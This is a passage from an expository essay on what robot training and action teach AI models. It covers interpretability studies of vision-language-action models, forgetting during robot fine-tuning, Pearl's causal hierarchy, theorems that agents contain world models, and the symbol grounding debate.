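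By this measure, wav2vec2 groups abstract words by meaning better than BERT does, which is hard to believe of a network trained only on sound. The scores may be inflated because the researchers calculated distances in eight dimensions chosen to separate the groups, and with 117 words and 768 dimensions to choose from, some separation is easy to find. The drop in the speech network is more convincing because the similarity between synonyms, a separate measure, also fell slightly in its later layers. However, the researchers tested only one pair of networks of each kind, so the difference may be due to how these particular networks were trained.

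Yang and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 that trained language models on touch data along with images and text, and they recommend adding haptic sensors and motion capture to future training. Their own questions would measure the benefit poorly, because the best models already answered those about touch, sound, taste and smell about as well as people did. A better test would cover things that people seldom write down, such as how far a ripe peach gives under a thumb or how a full cup feels when it starts to tip. A sensor can record these only while something presses the peach or tilts the cup, so collecting such data usually takes a human or robot hand.

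## What robot training changes inside the model

Developers train vision-language models (VLMs) on large collections of robot recordings, such as an arm's movements as it lifts a cup and what its cameras saw. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images, joint readings and an instruction, and outputs movements. This training might teach the network how things change when something acts on them. It might also damage the knowledge of facts and word meanings that the network gained from text and images, because it changes the weights that hold that knowledge.

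### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a carrot on a plate. The camera images enter the model as vectors, as in any VLM, and a small encoder can turn the arm's joint angles into another vector. The model then outputs an action chunk, a short series of movements. The robot carries it out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs movements as tokens, so predicting a movement is the same kind of task as predicting a word. Its developers divided the range of each movement into intervals and assigned each interval to a token that the language model rarely used. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres in one step and there are 250 intervals, each interval covers 0.4 millimetres.

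Other VLAs generate movements with a separate network, often called an action expert, which reads the VLM's activations. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, combines a VLM of about 3 billion parameters with a 300-million-parameter expert that attends to the VLM's vectors at every layer. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the action module's layers alternate between reading the VLM's output and processing the movements.

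As Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, both of these action modules learn by flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε,

a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa, with τ between 0 and 1

and trains the module's output v to point from the noise to the movement:

loss = average of ‖v(a_τ, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

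Here o is the VLM's encoding of the images and the instruction. Suppose the recorded movement is 4 centimetres forward and the noise is −2. Halfway between them, a_τ is 1, and the correct output is 4 − (−2) = 6. To produce a new movement, the module starts from noise and repeatedly adds a small fraction of its prediction. If it starts at −2 and always predicts 6, ten steps of 0.6 bring it to 4.

However they output movements, most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn them by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The training loss doesn't require the network to predict how a movement will affect the objects the robot handles.

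### Models that also predict the scene

World-action models add this requirement. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, contrast them with VLAs, most of which they describe as reactive. If o is the record of observations so far and ℓ is the instruction, then

VLA: actions = f(o, ℓ)

World-action model: (future observations, actions) = f(o, ℓ)

Some world-action models generate the future images and the actions together. Others first generate images of the task being completed, then work out which movements would lead from one image to the next:

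p(future | o, ℓ) × p(actions | o, future)

The second factor is known as inverse dynamics. Neither factor gives the probability of a future for a given action, p(future | o, actions), which the Shanghai team's definition of a world model requires. A planner of this kind might produce a convincing video of the carrot landing on the plate but be unable to predict what happens if the gripper closes too early. Lu and colleagues similarly warn that a future can look plausible without being achievable. So a world-action model is built to predict, but how well it represents the effects of actions depends on which of these probabilities it learns.

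### Traces of the future in OpenVLA

A VLA might also come to predict changes in the scene without any such requirement, much as Othello-GPT came to represent a board. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for this in 400 episodes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. The current scene would be trivial to find in the activations, because the camera shows it. They therefore trained probes to predict how the scene would change over the next K steps:

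Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t

Here e_t is the average of the image embeddings at step t. The probes read the residual stream at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The table gives the share of the variance in the change that the best probe explained on held-out data, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| LIBERO tasks | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
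| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Prediction improves with distance because noise makes up most of the change over a single step. As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues fitted probes to the image embeddings alone, and these did worse in all sixteen cases. The middle layers were the most informative. An early version of OpenVLA, which had less robot training, showed little sign of the effect.

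Molinari and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that OpenVLA has an internal world model. In twelve of the sixteen cases, the best probe appears to have received the embeddings as well as the activations, so it had more information than the baseline. A more serious problem is that the probe could predict the scene from the movement OpenVLA is about to output, even if the network had computed nothing about the consequences. A network about to output "move left" has to represent that movement somewhere in its layers, and the movement largely determines where the arm will be a few steps later. Adding OpenVLA's output movements to the baseline would show how much of the result this explains.

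OpenVLA also learned from demonstrations, which show what happens when a skilled operator does the task but very little of what happens when someone does it differently. Even a perfect probe on such recordings would show only that the network encodes how the task usually continues. And since Molinari and colleagues didn't change any activations, they can't tell whether this information affects OpenVLA's movements.

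### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) changed the activations in five VLAs. They extended patching from a single prediction to a whole episode. First they recorded a model's activations while it successfully performed task A. Then they gave it the scene and instruction for task B and, at every step, overwrote some of its activations with those from task A.

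In π0.5, researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer action expert. The robot then moved as it had in task A in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 trials, although the cameras showed scene B. The rate was about as high in the models X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57 per cent in GR00T N1.5 and 52 per cent in SmolVLA. These figures exclude moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally, which for X-VLA was 60 per cent of the time.

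The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm that could either put a soft toy in a bowl or stack blocks. Replaying activations recorded during stacking made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials, even though the instruction was to move the toy. Replaying the toy activations under the stacking instruction made it move the toy in 18 of 26. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. If another block was there, the arm picked it up, and otherwise it closed its hand on nothing.

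Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when someone shifts an object slightly. The replay alone doesn't establish this. The network has presumably computed where to move by the last layers of the action expert, so its activations there would contain coordinates even if it had located the object visually. Without the replay, the same arm did move to the displaced object.

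How VLAs behave when nobody interferes with them is better evidence for their conclusion. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to at most 38 per cent. In their own example, a VLA that reliably puts a tin of soup in a basket misses when they move the basket five centimetres. VLAs fine-tuned on a few scenes seem to rely heavily on where things usually are, though the degree depends on the model and the training data.

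### Words or visual habit

A robot that picks up the right object may be following the instruction or repeating what it always did in similar scenes. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction to distinguish between these possibilities. In LIBERO's object tasks, the scene largely shows what the robot should do, whereas in the goal tasks the same scene fits several instructions.

| Success with the instruction → without it | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
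|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |

The models rely on the instruction much more when the image doesn't determine the task. Imitation training should produce this pattern, because reading the instruction doesn't lower the training loss if a scene always comes with the same task. SmolVLA is an exception, since its success on the object tasks fell from 89 per cent to zero without an instruction. But the models never saw a blank instruction in training, so they may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

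Tests with misleading instructions reveal more. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. When the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task half the time. Yet a probe could identify the kind of instruction from each model's activations with over 99 per cent accuracy. Like the word maps that Lepori and colleagues called inert, an instruction can be present in the activations and have little effect on the model's output.

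However, in four of the five VLAs, editing the VLM's activations at the instruction positions made the robot pursue the right goal without an instruction. Random edits and edits taken from other tasks did not have this effect. This suggests that in models with a separate action expert, the VLM selects the goal and the expert works out the movement.

Wulff and Cangelosi studied smaller changes to the wording in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. At 10,000 moments from demonstrations of LIBERO's longer tasks, they altered the instruction by using a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the text. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed.

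GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both reacted strongly to a missing instruction and especially to a reversed direction, such as "right plate" for "left plate". In GR00T N1.7, the wording had most of its effect in the early layers, where the action module reads the VLM's output, while in π0.5 the effect was spread over the first layers and some later ones. π0.5 was more sensitive to verbs and GR00T N1.7 to nouns. But replacing a noun in GR00T N1.7's instruction with the name of an absent object had about the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. If the model used the noun to find the object, one would expect the absent object to have a larger effect.

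The locations are more reliable for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. Patching every layer is slow, so the researchers mostly estimated the effect from gradients:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_altered) · ∇M

where a is a layer's activation and M is the error. They checked these estimates against real patching in some layers. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the two methods even disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

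Wulff and Cangelosi compared every movement with the original demonstration, so they can show that a word influences the robot but not that the robot understands it. When "left" is changed to "right", the movement differs from the demonstration whether the robot correctly reaches for the other plate or just gets confused.

The two studies suggest that these robots follow words mainly where they needed them in training, and that they follow some words, such as directions, much more closely than others. Developers could probably change this by recording several tasks in every scene, so that the robot can never tell from the picture alone which task to do.

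### What movement training does to earlier knowledge

Developers start from a VLM because they want the robot to recognise things that its demonstrations don't contain. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the VLM's knowledge survives robot training. They used POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. After they trained Qwen3-VL, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, to control robots, its score fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. Mixing the robot data with an equal amount of general questions about images did not prevent the decline.

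Lost knowledge cannot explain a score as low as 0.04 per cent. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get about half of them right, so the retrained model must have stopped giving usable answers.

The same may be true of OpenVLA, which scored zero on ten of the twelve tests in *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025). On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, it scored zero in English but 43.0 in Chinese. The VLM its developers started from had scored 66.2 in English and 55.7 in Chinese. If OpenVLA had lost its knowledge of what things look like, it should have failed in both languages. Training on action tokens seems at least partly to have replaced its habit of answering questions in English, while leaving some of the knowledge behind those answers in place.

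*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robot skills. The researchers taught two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, ten tasks one after another and measured how much success on earlier tasks dropped as the models learned later ones. When the training for each new task included a fifth of the data from every earlier task, the average drop was under 3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 25 for smaller models without pretraining. With no old data, the VLAs forgot heavily, losing about 70 points or more on the object tasks. But a little further training restored the lost skills, so the weights must still have held much of what the model needed.

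That study is about forgetting robot tasks, not general knowledge, but the same method would work on Qwen3-VL. If briefly training the model on yes-or-no questions about a few objects restored its POPE score for all the others, the knowledge had survived.

### Ways to protect it

Hancock and colleagues kept most of a VLM's abilities by changing its weights as little as possible. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

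W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The training data also expressed the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", to which the original model already assigned far higher probability than to rare action tokens.

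After this training, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model kept over 85 per cent of its original performance on every test. A version that used LoRA with action tokens scored about as well, so the text format wasn't the main reason. But the text format did help the robot when it was asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who never appeared in the robot data. The text version succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and the token version in 30 per cent, so a model can keep its knowledge and still not apply it to movement. However, the text version took about six seconds to produce each set of movements and could only shift the gripper, not rotate it.

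Mixing general data into the training is more common, but the results are uneven. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a mixture in which captions, questions and other general material make up 3.4 per cent of the tokens. MolmoAct and π0.5 were both trained on mixtures of robot and general data. MolmoAct kept reasonable scores on several of the tests that Hancock and colleagues ran, whereas π0.5 scored below 30 per cent on nearly all of them.

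Another method prevents errors in the robot's movements from changing the VLM. In a VLA with an action expert, these errors normally produce gradients that pass back through the expert and change the VLM's weights. A stop-gradient operation, written sg, passes the VLM's activations forward unchanged but treats them as constants when the gradients are computed, so the gradients don't reach the VLM. Other developers freeze the VLM while they train the expert.

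TwinBrainVLA combines both ideas. It contains two copies of the same VLM, one frozen and one trained on robot data. At each layer, the trained copy attends to its own keys and values and to those of the frozen copy:

K = [sg(K_frozen); K_trained]

V = [sg(V_frozen); V_trained]

The frozen copy can't forget anything, and including it appears to help the robot. On four simulated tasks, Yu and colleagues report an average success rate of about 65 per cent with two copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 55 per cent with one. A single 8-billion-parameter VLM reached only 56 per cent, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. But tasks such as putting a spoon on a towel need little general knowledge, so the frozen copy may have helped by providing sharper visual features instead.

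### Does robot data help outside robotics?

If acting on objects taught a model something new about the physical world, the model should also do better at tasks that don't involve a robot. The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show this. The most prominent candidates are Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models, which plan and supervise a robot's work. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain*, DeepMind claims that version 1.6 beats the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash at pointing to objects, counting them, and recognising whether a task has succeeded. These skills are useful outside robotics, but the developers set out to improve them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of robot data from that of other specialised training.

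In July 2026, Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presented the next version as an advance in video understanding, tool use and cooperation between robots. According to ENTER.CO's *Google presenta Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model directs separate VLAs, which move the robot. The improvements the article lists, such as noticing when to stop filling a coffee cup, again concern work with robots.

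*LAP* (2026) describes another VLA that writes its movements in words. On types of robot arm it had not trained on, its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than with earlier ways of representing actions. The researchers suggest that developers could now mix robot data into the training of general VLMs, but they tested only robot arms.

Hancock and colleagues' results offer slight evidence that robot training has wider benefits. After training on robot movements written as text, Gemma 3 got worse on nine of twelve general tests and improved on three, including one on reading charts, where its score rose from 55.1 to 58.3. Its score fell from 50.6 to 43.3 on RealWorldQA, a test with questions about physical scenes in photographs, where experience with objects ought to help most. The training texts also included plans written by Google's Gemini 2.5, so the improvements may have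 come from that stronger language model rather than from the movements.

### A robot without robot training

Knowledge can also transfer from text and images to a robot. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small wheeled robot without changing the model's weights. At each step, the model received the current picture from the robot's camera, all earlier pictures and its own written reasoning, then chose to advance, reverse or turn. The robot found and touched a toy penguin in four of five trials. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded twice, reached the penguin without toppling it once, and failed to find it twice.

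In one run, the toy penguin was slightly left of centre in the picture, and the robot drove so far forward that the penguin went out of view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must now be to its left and turned that way. In another run, the robot drove into the penguin, backed up to see whether the penguin had fallen, and hit it again. Spinelli and Martins take this as a sign of a world model that developed without a body.

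Ten trials with one robot can't establish that. The model could have read in its own notes that the penguin was on the left, and turning towards the side where an object disappeared takes only a simple rule. Spinelli and Martins also assume that GPT-5.1 had no training on robot or simulator data, which outsiders can't check.

The trials do show that a general model can use camera images to correct its movements in a real room, with all its information about that room held in its context and activations. But that information was fragile. Later in the first run, while the penguin was still out of view to its left, GPT-5.1 detected a different penguin in the distance on its right and moved towards it instead.

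## What acting on the world teaches that observing cannot

Most of the robots in the previous section learned by imitating recorded movements, without trying others themselves. A learner can find out which things go together by watching, but it usually has to change one of them itself, or rely on someone who did, to find out what would happen.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. He gives these examples in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018):

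| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

At the first level, P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y in the cases where X happens to be 1. At the second, Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = 1)) for the probability of Y if someone sets X to 1, overriding whatever normally determines it. A shop owner, for example, can't tell from her sales records what would happen if she doubled a price, because whatever made the price high in the past may also have affected the customers. A counterfactual question, at the third level, is about how a case that has already happened would have turned out if X had been different.

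### Three machines with the same record

Suppose that an engineer has a long record of a machine with a warning light. X is 1 when the light is on, and Y is 1 when the machine is hot. The light is on half the time. The machine is hot 90 per cent of the time when the light is on and 10 per cent of the time when it is off. At least three explanations fit:

- The light causes the heat, perhaps because its circuit also feeds a heater.
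- A hidden fault, present half the time, always turns on the light. The machine is hot with a probability of 0.9 when it has the fault and 0.1 when it doesn't.
- The heat causes the light, through a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time.

All three produce the same record. The machine is hot with the light on in 45 per cent of cases and cool with the light off in another 45, and the other two combinations make up 5 per cent each.

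Now the engineer switches the light on by hand. If the light causes the heat, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. If a fault causes both, her hand has no effect on the fault, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the heat causes the light, the answer is also 0.5, because the machine is hot half the time whatever she does to the light. A longer record wouldn't help her choose, because the explanations all predict the same frequencies. But if she switches the light on twenty times at random moments, she should find the machine hot about 18 times under the first explanation and about 10 times under the others.

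She could also use further assumptions. If she knows that the machine always gets hot before the light comes on, the first explanation is wrong. And if she has a record of the fault, z, and is sure that nothing else affects both the light and the heat, she can use a formula that Pearl gives for this situation:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

This compares cases with the light on and off that have the same z. It fails here because the light and the fault always occur together, so the record contains no case with the light on and no fault. She creates such cases by switching the light on by hand.

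Someone who only observes can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug whose users survive 43 percentage points more often than other patients. Yet if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug looked good because doctors had given it to the patients it could help.

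### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are the rule. By their causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open for almost any system of causes. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between the first two levels there are no exceptions, because every system has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some action, and more data or computing power doesn't change this.

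Even acting on the world cannot always show what would have happened in a particular case if the action had been different. Suppose that in a trial, half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have survived. The trial would give the same result either way. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have survived without it in the second. No experiment can decide between the two, because nobody can both give the treatment to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. Similarly, a robot that has knocked over thousands of cups still needs assumptions to work out why one particular cup broke.

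Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, a learner can still learn about causes from observations if it has something extra, such as partial knowledge of what causes what. Pearl drew a harsher conclusion about machine learning in 2018, arguing that a system which only fits its data, without reference to anything outside them, stays at the level of association and can't reason about actions.

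### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Pearl's argument is about what a learner can get from its data. Two theorems from Google DeepMind instead assume an agent that already performs well and show what it must know.

The first is by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a decision that doesn't itself affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. Someone then changes the environment, tells the agent what changed, and gives it no chance to retrain. The agent must still decide nearly as well as possible, and must do so for every change of a certain kind to any variable, including random mixtures of changes. Richens and Everitt prove that such an agent has learned an approximate causal model of everything that influences the outcome it cares about. When the agent's decisions are perfect, so is the model, and for small shortfalls the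 error grows in proportion. (They exclude a negligible set of finely balanced environments.)

The warning light shows why. Imagine an inspector who must decide whether to wear gloves before touching the machine, without seeing the light. Gloves are worth the trouble if the machine has at least a 30 per cent chance of being hot. We tell her that, with probability r, someone has cooled the machine, and that otherwise someone has switched its light on. If p is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the chance that the machine is hot is (1 − r)p. A good inspector stops wearing gloves when

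(1 − r)p = 0.3

Her decision switches at r = 0.67 if the light causes the heat, and at r = 0.4 if it doesn't. We can calculate p by varying r and watching only her hands. Richens and Everitt's proof uses mixtures of changes in the same way to recover the whole causal model from the points at which the agent's decision switches.

Their theorem doesn't cover a robot that moves the objects it is dealing with, although they expect that it could. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here a world model is an estimate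 P̂ of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine such an estimate, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps and at most 0.045 if it can handle 101. So an agent that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

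In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, one goal could be for a machine to heat up on at most 80 of 100 presses of a switch, and the other for it to heat up on more than 80. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. We can then estimate how likely a press is to heat the machine by raising or lowering the threshold of 80 until the agent's choice changes.

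Richens and colleagues also prove that long goals are essential, because even a perfect agent needs no such model if it only aims at the immediate result of its next action. But the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. The agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to the conditions in its title.

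### Why the theorems don't give a location

Both proofs recover the world model from the agent's policy alone, the rule that connects what it receives to what it does, so two networks with the same policy yield the same model even if they work differently inside. A lookup table that made the same choices would also "contain" the model, although Li and colleagues' definition excludes tables for this reason.

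The recovered model also doesn't have to appear in the activations on any single run. In the glove example, each answer is only a yes or a no, and we get the probability of 0.9 only by combining the answers. The weights determine all those answers, so the information must be in the weights taken together. But the theorems don't identify which weights hold it, or show that the network ever computes the probability. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

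The theorems also apply only to agents that meet a certain standard of performance. Robots that miss a basket after someone moves it five centimetres don't meet it, so nothing follows from the theorems about what those robots know.

The two theorems also don't require the agent to have done its own experiments. The agents in the 2025 experiment learned from records, but these were records of random actions, and some of a language model's training data also contains actions.

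### Other people's experiments

Pearl's argument counts less heavily against language models because people write about what they did as well as what they observed. Someone posts on a forum that they replaced the bulb and the machine still overheated, and a scientist publishes the results of a trial. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such results still contain information about interventions when someone else reads them. The same is true for a language model, although the results are passive data for it because it didn't choose the experiments.

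Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network can learn how to experiment from such data. They created systems of five variables, with different causal links each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn to find the links, then used them to maximize a chosen variable. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating records of the expert.

D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but it did in the tests, where changing D was sometimes the best way to raise E. The agent now did its own experiments and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, the agent got a hint about which five mattered and tested only those, even in combinations that were missing from its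 training.

They then gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, a similar task in words. In each episode, one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which property. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the properties. Chinchilla could solve episodes that depended on the third only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

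The weights didn't change during the tests, so the agents and Chinchilla must have held the results of their new experiments in their activations. Their weights already held a strategy for finding causes, which they had learned from passive data, but they learned the causes in each new system by acting.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) are much more sceptical. In *Causal Parrots*, they argue that language models can't be causal and only recite causal facts that people have put into text. Suppose someone writes in a manual that overheating turns on the warning light. Asked what happens when the light is switched on by hand, a model can correctly reply that this won't heat the machine. The question is at Pearl's second level, but the model can answer it using a pattern in text, which is at the first. Zečević and colleagues also report that the models of the time were weak even at reciting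 causal facts.

This is a plausible account of how models answer questions about well-known causes. It fits Lampinen and colleagues' results less well, since Chinchilla could not have learned from any text which property mattered in a new episode. But the test was easy in other ways, because Chinchilla picked from short lists of possible actions and the researchers had selected the worked examples that produced the best results on the two familiar properties. The test therefore shows that a language model can follow an experimental procedure in a new case, but it is weaker evidence that a model could devise one.

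Reciting causal facts is also less of a defect than it sounds. Most people know that smoking causes cancer without having run a study, and that is still knowledge of cause and effect. Reciting becomes a problem when the text is wrong or when nobody has done the experiment.

### Watching video, then adding movements

Video is another record of what other people did. A film of someone pushing a cup shows an action and its effect, but it doesn't include the commands that moved the hand. Lu and colleagues describe latent action pretraining, a method that tries to fill them in. An encoder turns successive frames into vectors z_t and z_{t+1}, and two networks then learn together:

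u_t = an action inferred from z_t and z_{t+1}

ẑ_{t+1} = F(z_t, u_t)

The inferred action u_t is whatever helps F predict the next frame. Because the first network receives that frame as input, u_t can include the push of the hand, a gust of wind or a movement of the camera. In a film of the faulty machine, a single u_t could stand for "the light comes on and the machine heats up". It would then encode the correlation without establishing whether one causes the other. Training on robot data can later link these inferred actions to real movements.

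Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, has an encoder that first learned from a very large amount of video by predicting vectors that represent the hidden parts of each clip, instead of the pixels themselves. Its developers then trained a predictor on a much smaller set of robot recordings, which included the arm's movements, to estimate the result of each movement. To plan, the software tests possible movements in this predictor and chooses the ones whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. This suggests that a network can learn a lot about how things look and move by watching, and needs comparatively little robot data to connect movements with their effects.

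Even recordings that include the robot's movements can mislead a network. Suppose the person steering the robot knows which cups are full and moves those more slowly. Full cups spill more easily, so the recordings may show more spills when the robot moves slowly. If the recordings don't show which cups are full, a network could learn that moving slowly causes spills. If the robot chose its speed at random for a while, the recordings would show the real effect of speed, for the same reason that the engineer learned something by switching on the light herself.

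*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, as the Shanghai team does. But it also counts a written instruction as an action, which makes the requirement easier to meet because the instruction already specifies the result.

### What is left for acting to add

A language model can learn causes from text if people have already found them and written them down. To find the causes in a machine that nobody has tested, someone has to act on it or know enough about how it works to rule out other explanations. A learner that acts for itself has three further advantages.

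It can choose the test that settles its own question. In the warning light example, there are two obvious experiments:

| Explanation | Machine is hot after someone switches on the light | Light is on after someone heats the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The light causes the heat | 90% | 50% |
| A hidden fault causes both | 50% | 50% |
| The heat causes the light | 50% | 90% |

Suppose a model reads a log of a thousand trials in which someone switched on the light and found the machine hot half the time. It can reject the first explanation, but it can't choose between the other two, and another thousand trials of the same kind wouldn't help. A learner with access to the machine would heat it a few times to find out.

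To measure how much a language model gains from choosing its own experiments, researchers could let one copy of a model choose and run experiments, then train a second copy on the full transcript. Both copies would see the same results, so if the first still did better, the benefit would have come from choosing. Lampinen and colleagues expect models trained by acting to learn more robust strategies, and they cite evidence that active learning can be more efficient in people, animals and artificial agents.

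Acting also exposes a learner to its own mistakes. A robot that errs on 2 per cent of steps will get through a 50-step task without an error only 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). After an error, it may be in a situation that never occurs in recordings of skilled operators, so it has nothing to imitate. People can record how to recover from errors, but they have to guess which errors the robot will make, whereas a robot that practises finds them itself.

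Acting also provides current information about a particular place. A language model can learn from manuals what usually makes a machine overheat, but not whether a particular machine has a fault today. A camera is often enough to find out, but a locked drawer looks the same as an unlocked one, and an opaque cup looks the same full or empty, so the robot has to pull the drawer or lift the cup. Richens and colleagues argue that where an environment is too hard to model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while acting in it, and can learn only as fast as it can interact. A program can press a simulated switch a million times in an afternoon, but a robot that presses a real one and waits for the machine to warm up may manage a few dozen.

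## Whether words need direct contact with the world to refer

A word refers when it picks out a thing or a kind of thing, so that what someone says with it can be right or wrong about that thing. People refer to Napoleon and to electrons without having seen them, so a speaker doesn't need direct contact with everything they talk about. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker with no direct contact with anything, such as a language model trained only on text, can refer. A robot can find out that a drawer is locked by pulling at it, but that doesn't settle whether the robot's word "drawer" refers to drawers.

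### A dictionary and an octopus

Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set out step by step. Someone who knows no language gets a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. They can look up any string of characters, but they will find only more strings. As an argument, it runs:

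1. A system that receives only symbols can connect each symbol only to other symbols.
2. Connections between symbols don't determine what any of the symbols is about.
3. So the symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them, unless the system can connect some of them to things in another way.

Harnad was writing about older AI programs, which handled arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. A language model's vectors are not arbitrary, because their positions reflect how people use words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the grounding problem still applies, because the vectors are learned only from text.

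In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad says that to connect words to the world, a system has to be able to recognise things and handle them. It needn't do so for every word, because he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Someone who can recognise a chair and a wheel can learn "wheelchair" from a definition. Blind people can learn about colour from what sighted people say because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience.

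A text-only model has grounded none of the 1,000 words. On Harnad's view, a robot body could therefore make a model's words refer when they otherwise would not, though he would expect this only of an autonomous robot with abilities close to a person's. A camera alone would at most let the model recognize things, not handle them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which knows nothing of life on land, taps the cable and learns to predict their messages very accurately. Bender and Koller claim that it will never grasp what the messages mean:

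1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
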